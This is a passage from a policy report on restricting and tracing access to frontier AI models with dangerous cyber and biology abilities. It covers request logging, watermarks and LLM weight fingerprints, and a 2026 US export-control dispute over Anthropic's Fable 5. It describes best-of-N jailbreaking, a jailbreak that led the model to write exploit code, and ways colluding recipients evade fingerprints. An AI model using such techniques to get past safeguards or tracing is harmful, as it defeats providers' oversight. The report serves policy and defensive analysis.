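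AI makes this second race faster. Experts once needed days or weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack, but AI can now do it in minutes or hours, according to the security company BullWall's summary of a warning from the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the financial system. An attacker may not need a Mythos-class model for this, because they can use the patch to locate the flaw. If a weaker public model is enough, restricting the strongest models would offer little protection.

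Installing patches often takes much longer than that. Poireault's magazine also reported that the credit-rating company Moody's found that flaws attackers exploit typically take three months to patch, which is longer than the nine weeks between Glasswing's launch and the release of Fable 5.

Overloaded maintainers may also shorten defenders' head start themselves. Since 26 October, curl has required reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to be posted publicly, because of what its maintainers call an "avalanche" of reports. This policy reserves private review time for the most serious flaws, but it lets attackers read about the others as soon as the maintainers do.

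A developer can make better use of the early-access period by paying for repairs as well as searches for vulnerabilities. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support towards disclosing and fixing vulnerabilities and installing patches. Early access could also go to companies that distribute software updates and protect older systems, since they help users who would otherwise be slow to install patches. Even so, the November count suggests that repairs to open-source software still lag far behind the discovery of vulnerabilities.

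### Whether a window works in biology

The argument for a defensive window is weaker in biology because countermeasures take longer to produce. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first widely used vaccines about 11 months later. That was exceptionally fast, but still far longer than the four-month lead that SecureBio estimates for closed models. Manufacturers then had to produce billions of doses.

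The formula from the bank example shows how much the speed of repair matters. If defenders have a model to themselves for six months and a repair takes two weeks on average, almost no weaknesses remain at the end. If a countermeasure takes two years on average, about 78% remain. The two-year figure is invented, and for HIV it would be far too optimistic.

Defenders against biological threats also know less about what they will face. A programmer can search a finished piece of code for flaws, but a vaccine developer cannot easily prepare for a virus that nobody has designed yet. Using an AI model to imagine such viruses could itself create dangerous information.

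Some biological defences can improve within months. Companies that sell DNA could use early access to test whether their screening software misses disguised dangerous sequences, and then update it. Laboratories could improve tests that detect a wide range of pathogens. A short period of restricted access makes sense for these uses. But if an ability would help someone make a pathogen with no available countermeasure, the developer would need to keep it restricted until a defence exists.

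## How use, copies and leaks are traced

Vetting and safeguards will not stop every misuse, so providers also need traceability, the ability to link a use, copy or leak to the person or organisation behind it. Investigators may want to trace a request to the person who made it, a leaked file to the recipient it came from, or a derivative model to the released model that was further trained, compressed or merged to make it. Each task relies on different records.

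| Tracing | Records | Who can read them | What a match proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request to a person | The account, time, location, prompt and answer | The provider, the customer or both | The request came from this account, though someone else may have been using it |
| A leaked file to its recipient | A list of the hidden mark in each recipient's copy | The organisation that sent out the copies | The leak came from this recipient's copy, though a thief may have taken it |
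| A derivative model to its source | Secret test questions, or measurements of the weights | Usually the developer of the source model | The model descends from the source, whoever altered it |

### Logs of hosted models

A provider that hosts a model can log every request, but many business customers had "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider deletes prompts and answers after processing them. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this by default for its Mythos-class models, including the public Fable versions. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company now keeps prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, blocks requests to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unless the customer has turned on data sharing.

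Anthropic's reason is that a classifier that checks requests one at a time can miss an attack spread over many. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, for example, an attacker keeps rewording the same prompt, often hundreds of times, until one version gets past the safeguards. A single version may look like an ordinary question, but the series reveals the attack. Spies and extortionists can also split a campaign across several sessions and accounts.

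By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. After 30 days, Anthropic deletes everything except flagged material and anything the law requires it to keep. This reduces the harm to privacy but also limits investigations. If a company discovers a break-in six weeks after the attacker used the model, Anthropic will already have deleted any prompts that the automated systems missed.

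Providers can spot some warning signs without reading the content. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) suggest watching for a sudden rise in the volume of data a user downloads, access from an unexpected country, or heavy downloading in the week before someone leaves their job. They wrote about biological data, but a model provider can monitor accounts in the same way. Normal activity is hard to define, since a penetration tester may send thousands of requests one week and none the next, or log in from a client's office abroad. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that providers lack good baselines of ordinary activity and so risk many false alarms.

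A log is also of little use if a whole department shares one API key, because it shows only which organisation made the request. Named seats narrow the search to the people on an approved team. Short-lived keys narrow it by date, since a key that expires after seven days can't have been used on the tenth day. Anthropic requires members of its Red Team and Specialized tiers to turn API keys off, and will extend this to Defense Access on 15 December 2026. It recommends that software instead log in through the organisation's own identity system and receive temporary credentials. That system can record which program asked for access. OpenAI ties Daybreak access to the organisation, workspace and API project named in the approval.

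### The conflict with customers' privacy

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program requires data retention for all its members. But a security team's prompts may describe unfixed flaws in its own systems, and banks, hospitals and law firms handle information that outsiders may not be allowed to see. Anthropic therefore lets an organisation that has a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos models use every model in the programme without retention, as long as the work is internal. Firms that build defensive products for customers do not get this exception.

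As a result, Anthropic may have no prompts to examine from some of the accounts with the loosest cybersecurity safeguards. That risk may be acceptable for a closely regulated bank that monitors its own staff, but the bank then has to notice a stolen login itself. Amazon Bedrock, a platform that offers Claude and other models, does not yet support the human review that the programme normally requires, so only organisations exempt from retention can use the programme there.

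Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that data retention would be unpopular and could harm its business, especially if competitors did not follow. A week later, OpenAI, its main competitor, promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) not to follow Anthropic in requiring retention.

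OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, which keeps prompts and answers on the customer's computers, or encrypted on OpenAI's with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests. If they find one, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity but not what the user wrote. OpenAI can act against the account on that basis, and the customer can choose to share the conversation in an appeal. OpenAI makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which the law requires it to report. Daybreak approval does not by itself give a customer zero data retention.

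In September, Anthropic moved closer to this design. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of traffic for signs of cyberattacks, biological misuse and stolen credentials, then sends warnings to the customer's staff, who investigate. More than 100 companies helped design the system, and Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from the autumn. In the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can use Fable models internally with zero retention, though the safeguards that check requests in real time still apply.

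Both designs work well when the customer is the victim, for instance when an outsider has stolen an employee's login. They are weaker when the customer is dishonest, because it would be investigating itself, or when a member of the security team can dismiss a warning about their own work. OpenAI can still close an account after a warning, but without the prompts it may struggle to tell an attack from an authorised test. A provider that can read less therefore depends more on having vetted the customer properly.

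### Marks hidden in files

Once a file leaves the provider's computers, the provider's logs no longer show what happens to it. The provider can instead hide a mark in the file before sending it. A watermark identifies the file's origin and may be the same in every copy. A recipient-specific fingerprint is different in each copy, so a leaked copy reveals whose it was. (Researchers who work on AI models also use "fingerprint" for a mark that identifies only the model's owner.)

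Bloomfield and colleagues mention a way to mark genetic data. Cells read the protein-coding parts of DNA in groups of three letters, and several groups can have the same meaning. GAA and GAG, for example, both code for the amino acid glutamate. A provider can choose either one without changing the protein, and each choice stores one bit of information. Twenty such choices allow

2^20 = 1,048,576

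different copies, enough for about a million recipients.

Twenty bits are not enough in practice, because people edit files. If editing has a 5% chance of changing each marked position, the chance that all 20 bits survive is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If the provider has given out all million codes, a single wrong bit will match an innocent recipient's code. The provider can store each bit in five places and use the majority value, which takes 100 positions but raises the chance of reading the whole code correctly to about 98%. It can also leave most codes unused. With only 100 recipients, a randomly scrambled code would match one of theirs about once in 10,000 cases.

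*NCorr-FP* (2025), which presents a fingerprint for data tables, considers deliberate attackers who delete rows or columns, change values, or concentrate their changes on the records most important to the fingerprint. Recipients can also compare their copies to find where their codes differ. Two random 20-bit codes differ in ten places on average, and the recipients can change those bits as they like. They cannot see the ten places where their codes agree, but 1,024 of the roughly one million possible codes share those ten bits, so the provider would be left with about a thousand suspects.

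Attackers can also plant watermarks to frame innocent people. Bloomfield and colleagues want watermarks that attackers can neither erase nor misuse in this way, and that do not make the data less useful. They accept that keeping a watermark intact through editing, DNA synthesis and laboratory work is still difficult. They would require watermarks only for the more dangerous kinds of pathogen data.

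Other proposed tools include audit logs and decoys. An audit log records who opened or changed a file, when and how, and a cryptographic signature on each entry reveals later tampering. It works only if every tool and storage system feeds into it, which institutions often resist because of the extra administration. A decoy is a fake record that honest users have little reason to open, such as a realistic entry for a protein that could not actually fold. Opening it triggers an alert. A provider could also give each recipient a different decoy and see which one turns up in a leak. The decoy must not be so convincing that a scientist uses it in real research.

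### Fingerprints in model weights

Developers can fingerprint a language model by training it to give particular answers to secret questions. If a suspected copy gives the same answers, it probably derives from the fingerprinted model. The developer can test this through a chat window or API, without seeing the weights.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, planted up to 24,576 question-and-answer pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, without much loss of performance. They chose sensible but unlikely answers because random ones damaged the model more and were easier to lose. After they fine-tuned the model on a standard set of instructions, 77% of the pairs survived when they had planted 1,024, and just over 60% when they had planted 8,192. An earlier method using random answers kept only 8.9% of 1,024 pairs under the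 same protections for performance.

A fingerprint does not need to survive completely. Nasery and colleagues pick each answer at random from k candidates, so an unrelated model has at most a 1 in k chance of giving it. If a developer asks M questions and m answers match, the probability of so many matches by accident is at most:

exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²)

They used k = 3. If 15 of 20 answers match, this limit is about 0.1%. The developer still has good reason to plant more pairs, since each test may reveal a secret question that other users of the model can then block.

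Later tests were less encouraging for this method. In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared six fingerprints on Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller open-weight model. They fine-tuned each fingerprinted model separately on four datasets and checked whether the fingerprint was still detectable.

| Fingerprint | What the developer looks for | Detected after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
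| PROSE | Private sentence structures in answers on one subject | 4 of 4 |
| CTCC | Planted answers that depend on links between parts of a conversation | 4 of 4 |
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Fixed answers to 8 secret prompts | 3 of 4 |
| Chain & Hash | Fixed answers to 10 secret prompts | 2 of 4 |
| Semantically Conditioned Watermarking | A statistical pattern of words in mathematical answers | 1 of 4 |
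| Scalable Fingerprinting (Nasery and colleagues) | Unlikely answers to 1,024 secret prompts | 0 of 4 |

Nasery and colleagues had reported 77% survival on one of the four sets. The two teams used different base models, and Sun and colleagues planted all six marks with similar training settings rather than the settings each mark's inventors had used. They also recorded only whether a mark passed its detection threshold, so the zero does not mean every planted answer disappeared. Still, a survival rate measured on one model is a poor predictor of the rate on another.

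PROSE is Sun and colleagues' own method, which is a reason to test it independently. They trained the model to write conclusions to its mathematical answers that follow private patterns of meaning, which can be worded in many ways. To check a suspicious model, the owner asks it 100 ordinary mathematics questions and counts the conclusions that fit the patterns. More than 22 matches count as proof, a threshold meant to keep false alarms below one in 1,000. Marked models typically produced 96 to 100 matches.

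The method also worked after distillation, in which someone trains a new model on a marked model's answers without copying its weights. When 5% of the 1,000 training examples were mathematics questions of the right kind, 57 of the new model's 100 answers fitted the patterns, but the test failed when there were no such questions. The other five fingerprints failed at every percentage tested. Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the private patterns, and accept that someone who worked them out might be able to remove the mark.

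Other developers also report that their fingerprints survive well. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) found that most of its marked models kept their fingerprints after fine-tuning on general instructions or medical conversations. Such tests mostly cover retraining done for ordinary reasons, so they provide less evidence about a well-funded attacker who knows the method and is trying to defeat it.

### Recipients who pool their models

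To find out who leaked a model, the developer has to plant a different set of marks in each copy. Recipients can then run their copies side by side on the same question and withhold the answer whenever the outputs differ.

Nasery and colleagues counter this by giving each mark to a random subset of recipients. Any small group will then share some marks, which its members cannot find by comparing answers. For each mark that appears in the suspicious model, the developer adds a point to every recipient who was given it, then accuses the one with the highest score. In a simulation with 2,048 recipients, each mark went to about 24% of them. The method almost always identified one member of a group of three once there were more than 2,048 marks in total, or about 500 per copy.

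The number of marks needed grows slowly with the number of recipients (N) but very quickly with the size of the group (K). For a chance of failure δ, it is at most proportional to:

2^K × K^(K+1) × log(N/δ)

Going from two colluders to three multiplies this limit by about 20. Nasery and colleagues doubt that large groups will be common, because a group of K has to run K models to answer each question. But a group can avoid this by blending its copies into one model. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that a weighted average of two recipients' image generators can have a fingerprint that does not reliably match either recipient's. As a defence, it proposes marking the copies so that blending them produces a model that works badly.

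*ZK-Trace* (2026) reports better results for tracing blended models. In 16 rounds of tests, each with ten marked copies, the method identified all 160 single copies. When two copies were averaged together, it traced 712 of the 720 resulting models to a guilty recipient and never accused an innocent one. The tested models recognised images or interference with satellite navigation, and the mark was designed for two colluders, so the results may not hold for a large language model or a larger group of colluders.

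### Linking a derivative to its source

Developers can also measure how similar two models are, which requires no planted mark and so works for models already released. The results depend heavily on the measure used. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), one similarity score based on the weights fell almost to zero after pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller. Another score stayed below 0.58, where 1 is a perfect match. The paper's new method stayed close to 1 after fine-tuning. These methods need access to the model's internal workings, so they are little help if the suspect offers the model only through an API.

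Proof that one model was derived from another may show that someone broke a licence, or help a developer find altered copies of a model that turned out to be dangerous, but it does not identify who altered the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that people can repeatedly download, modify and re-upload open-weight models, which makes each new derivative harder to attribute. It therefore proposes no tracing for low-risk educational models, records of use by identified people for its middle tier, and full records of identity, use and origin for frontier systems.

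### Deterrence and stolen identities

Tracing may deter people who have something to lose. *BlackCATT* (2026) argues that recipients who pool their copies cannot reliably estimate their chance of getting caught, so even an imperfect fingerprint should discourage them. This is plausible for a scientist who could lose their career, but less so for a criminal in a country that will not prosecute. The technical tests measure whether a mark survives, not whether it changes anyone's behaviour.

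Tracing also helps investigators find the source of a leak and prevent another, but it can't undo the first. If Stability AI had fingerprinted every early copy of Stable Diffusion, it might have discovered whose copy leaked, but the weights would still have been public. Carter and Butchello add that anyone with a full model can remove its watermarks.

Stolen identities are the most serious weakness in tracing. Anthropic reports that some attempted misuse of AI models involved credentials stolen from business customers. The logs then lead to the victim, whose identity check was genuine. Similarly, a fingerprint identifies the laboratory that received a file, not the intruder who copied it. Investigators at least learn where to start. To catch the thief during the theft, the provider has to notice unusual activity on the account. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest checking how a user types and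 moves the cursor, which is hard to imitate, but this would require tracking every honest user for months.

### Legal duties

Much of this record-keeping is voluntary, and the law differs widely between countries. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to document serious incidents and report them to regulators. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these requirements a year later. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. It does not require these developers to verify every user's identity.

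Since January 2023, China has gone further by requiring providers of services that generate or alter text, images, audio or video to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number. Its Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, although the logs need not contain everything a user typed. Since November 2025, operators have also had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours.

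The United States has proposed similar duties but has been slow to adopt them. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security in January 2024, proposed that US companies renting out computing power verify the identities of their foreign customers. The Bureau compared this to "know your customer" checks in other industries, and would also apply it to foreign resellers. The proposal covers the use of rented computers to train large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. It could therefore help trace people who rent computers to retrain a leaked model, which would not appear in any model provider's logs. It would not cover people who use their own machines, or foreigners who pass as American customers.

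The rule still appears to be a proposal in late 2026. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted, but this is based on a copy from March 2025.

California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, normally within 15 days. The theft of a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a dangerous model could be stolen without the developer having to report it under this law.

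A federal law from March 2022 will require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents and ransom payments once the government finishes the detailed rules. The government published a draft in April 2024 and was still planning public meetings on it for June 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *DHS Hosts Virtual Meetings on Critical Infrastructure Cyber Rules* (2026). Officials had not yet decided whether to add specific criteria for cloud providers, according to PolicyRisk's *CISA Hosts Cyber Snitch Sessions for Infra Bigwigs*.

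## When governments decide who gets access

Until June 2026, US developers mostly decided who could use a new model and when. That month the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, then approved some American organisations to use one of them again. It also asked OpenAI to offer its new model to only a few customers at first. Officials did this without any law written for AI models.

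### The June executive order

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It sets up a review of models with advanced cybersecurity abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. A participating developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and works with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get access next.

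Participation is voluntary, and the order states that these provisions do not authorise a compulsory licence or permit. The 30 days come before the release to other trusted partners, although some news reports described them as a review before public release. The government is therefore the first recipient in a staged release, ahead of selected defenders and the public. The order also tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

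Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May, but the signing was delayed, reportedly after calls from technology leaders, including the investor David Sacks, his former AI adviser (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). An earlier plan would have given the government 90 days, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. According to the same analysis, the review might become nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that refused could face national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

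### The bar on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government used a compulsory power ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected cyberdefenders |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for foreign nationals to use either model; Anthropic suspends both for everyone |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations; OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners |
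| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both Anthropic models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public; Mythos 5 is still limited to some US organisations |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and its customers would also have struggled to control access. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that many companies had built the models into internal tools, which a foreign employee or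 contractor might use without logging in to Claude.

An administration official gave Axios (2026) the security case. Another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos. Officials asked Anthropic to pause the release, and when that failed, Lutnick sent the letter. The official wanted a defensive window in which the model was locked down while the government strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

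Anthropic had helped create the alarm. Sacks, who now co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, recalled that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks thought there was some truth in the claim.

The jailbreak report came from Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. Its researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Anthropic gave the same work to other models. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration.

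Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former security chief at Facebook, said almost nobody in the industry believed there was "any factual basis for this action". Stamos had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, the Miami Herald reported.

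Stamos has the stronger argument about the jailbreak itself. If a small, older model can do the same work, blocking Fable 5 does little to hinder an attacker. Officials could still have had grounds for concern. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so only its safeguards keep the public from Mythos-level abilities, and someone who finds a small gap in them may find a larger one. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. The government has not published that evaluation, so outsiders cannot compare it with Anthropic's tests.

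Nationality was also a poor test of who might misuse the models. In principle, the letter left an American criminal free to use Fable 5 while barring a Canadian hospital's security team.

### How the restrictions ended

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. It also promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic made its security commitments.

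Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it has fewer safeguards. That order makes sense under tiered access, because Mythos 5 went first to a small group of government-approved organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, whereas anyone could use Fable 5. Fable 5 had been offline for 19 days. The wider group of Glasswing partners, American and foreign, waited longer for Mythos 5 while Anthropic negotiated with officials.

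Anthropic argues that the dispute arose partly because nobody had agreed how to judge the severity of a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has started drafting a scale with four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn the result into a real attack
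- how easily other people can find the technique

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two. Officials could use a scale like this to decide in advance when to act, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in a standard that would have spared its own product. The government would need to run the tests itself or have someone independent run them.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

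The legal basis for the letter was weak. Lutnick used an "is informed" notice, by which the Commerce Department privately tells one company it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department had often used such notices to restrict sales of computer chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the notice to Anthropic unprecedented because it targeted the mere use of a model.

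Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Lutnick cited. One, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, covers military intelligence users from listed countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to nearly all foreigners and did not explain what military intelligence use it meant to prevent. The other, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

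Even if both provisions apply to Fable 5, the government still has to show that using it counts as an export. US rules treat the release of technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Someone who receives the weights has probably received the technology. But a Fable 5 user sends questions and gets answers without seeing the weights or the code. In 2016 the Commerce Department wrote that potential access to technology alone is not a release, and it has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

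The department could reply that a user can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. The law review essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that computers run. Skilled people can sometimes work backwards from object code to the source code, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of copying Fable 5 through its answers probably does not make a chat with it an export.

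The rules also exempt software that is already widely disseminated. A developer that had published its weights for anyone to download would seem to have a good claim to this exemption. Export law may therefore give the government the least control over the most open releases, even though these cannot be withdrawn.

On 18 June, members of Congress asked the department to explain its legal authority and how it evaluates models, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). The company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the restrictions on 23 June, a week before they ended. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler later confirmed the decision had gone through no interagency review and said none was required. Ordinary licence applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments.

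### GPT-5.6 Sol's limited launch

OpenAI showed government officials its plans for GPT-5.6 before the launch. At their request, and without a legal order, it began the release on 26 June with a small group of partners, which it did not name. News reports said the Trump administration had approved these customers, but OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government.

OpenAI had rated Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. The company accepted that such tests cannot cover every way of combining a model with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release.

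OpenAI still objected to the government's role. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, cyberdefenders, businesses and foreign partners. OpenAI had agreed to the process because it thought cooperation was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

That calculation proved right. Testers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer their questions. The public release followed on 9 July, after 13 days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that officials had raised concerns for the company to resolve in a "collaborative back and forth", according to Quartz (2026).

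Accounts differ on who made the final decision. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission for the release. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide on their releases. But when Fable 5 returned, Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, GovCon Wire reported.

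The two companies' experiences suggest that the review is not purely voluntary. Anthropic refused a request to pause and lost both models within days of their launch. OpenAI accepted a request two weeks later, and its model was on general sale within another two weeks. Kessler made the same point to Congress, saying that companies now know the export control bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the executive order.

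### Secret thresholds and private lists

The framework the order called for could have made the process more predictable. Officials went through a draft with several large technology companies on 4 August and finished it that month. But the White House chose to share the details only with selected companies, Forlini (2026) reported. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished in September, and it had not been published by mid-October.

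There is good reason to keep the test tasks secret. Rival states could learn from a published list what the NSA worries about, and developers could train their models to do badly on those tasks. There is less reason to keep the public from knowing the general threshold, the criteria for choosing trusted partners or the route for an appeal. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of companies attended the August briefing, and that smaller and open-source developers fear rules that favour large companies with closed models.

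Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised ethical and safety concerns about the use of AI in war. Altman confirmed in July that OpenAI was discussing a possible government stake in the company. Neither fact proves that politics influenced a release, but a government in a dispute with one developer and in talks with another needs to be able to show that it treated them alike. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that officials were deciding "company by company" who gets access, with "No law. No process. No oversight", O'Brien reported.

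Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law, with clear rules based on technical evidence.

### From open weights to approval before release

Two years earlier, the US government had mainly been worried about the release of dual-use models with open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), also part of the Commerce Department, reported on these models in July 2024. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* sets out three choices: restrict the weights, monitor the risks and prepare to respond, or accept and promote openness. The first choice includes a compulsory staged release, in which the developer would widen access only as it learned more about the risks.

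The NTIA judged that the evidence did not yet justify restricting the publication of model weights. It recommended monitoring, and wanted the government to build the expertise to impose restrictions if the evidence changed. It warned that restrictions could slow safety research and drive talent abroad, and that the risks would persist if other countries did not impose similar limits. Some commenters on the report argued that publishing weights is speech protected by the First Amendment.

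The warning about other countries also applies to June 2026. A Chinese model could reproduce the work that had alarmed officials, and a letter to Anthropic did not restrict that model. The NTIA had also expected the government to build its capacity to evaluate models before acting. CAISI now does such evaluations, but Lutnick acted under export rules written for other purposes.

By December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to fill this gap, none of which is law. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

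| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

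The MONITOR Act would depart most sharply from the June order, which disclaims any compulsory approval. A government that can only block models must act to stop a release. An approval rule makes developers wait until the government agrees, so a slow or understaffed regulator would delay every advanced model, including the safe ones, and defenders would be among those harmed by the delay.

Requiring government approval before release makes the most sense for open-weight models, because their release can't be undone, while the government can order changes to a hosted model later. Approval alone would not have prevented the June dispute. US and British government testers had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and Amazon's report still reached the government afterwards. A regulator would also need a fair procedure for acting on evidence that appears after a release.

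The European Union's AI Act does not require approval before release and relies mostly on action afterwards. The developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, protect it against theft and reduce its risks. If an evaluation gives the Commission serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

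Unlike Lutnick's letter, this procedure rests on published grounds and gives the developer procedural rights. But it may be too slow to deal with a jailbreak that attackers are already using. The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since August 2026, so there is little experience to judge them by.

### Access across borders

Although European law can keep a model off the European market, it cannot make an American company offer one there. The June letter exposed Europe's dependence on American companies. The British defence think tank RUSI argues in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that decisions about who may use frontier models are moving from open politics into national security policy.

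Government testers abroad may also be losing access. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. The Financial Times reported that the company had not given it to the UK's AI Security Institute before release, although it had given similar US organisations access. The institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards a few months earlier. Kelly describes fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among US developers.

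It is unclear whether Anthropic made this choice alone. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as unknown whether the unpublished US framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, other countries will have to rely on American test results for models that could be used to attack their networks. Otherwise, Anthropic could reverse the decision for its next model.

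Excluding foreign defenders does less harm where everyone uses the same software. When an American company uses Mythos 5 to find and fix a flaw in its operating system, a hospital in Kenya can install the update. But the hospital gets no such help with software that no American company maintains, such as a program written for its own use, and neither does the operator of a national payment system built locally. Those systems may be the least protected once attackers obtain an equally capable model.

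The US government now also helps decide which individual users get access. Anthropic works with US officials to review applications for Specialized Access, its tier for teams authorised to attack critical systems. The officials may know things that a company cannot, such as that an applicant is a front for a foreign intelligence service. But if a European power company's team applied to test its own grid, a foreign government would help decide whether it could use the model, and the team would have to tell that government which systems it wanted to attack.

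## What controlled access to national scientific data has shown

Scientific institutions decided who could use sensitive research data long before AI developers began vetting users. They open controlled-access data only to approved people for approved projects. Some of these collections have had tens of thousands of users over more than a decade, so their history shows how vetting, contracts and technical limits work in practice. The main case in this section is UK Biobank, a British charity that holds health data on 500,000 volunteers. In April 2026 it learned that people were offering some of that data for sale.

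### How UK Biobank admits researchers

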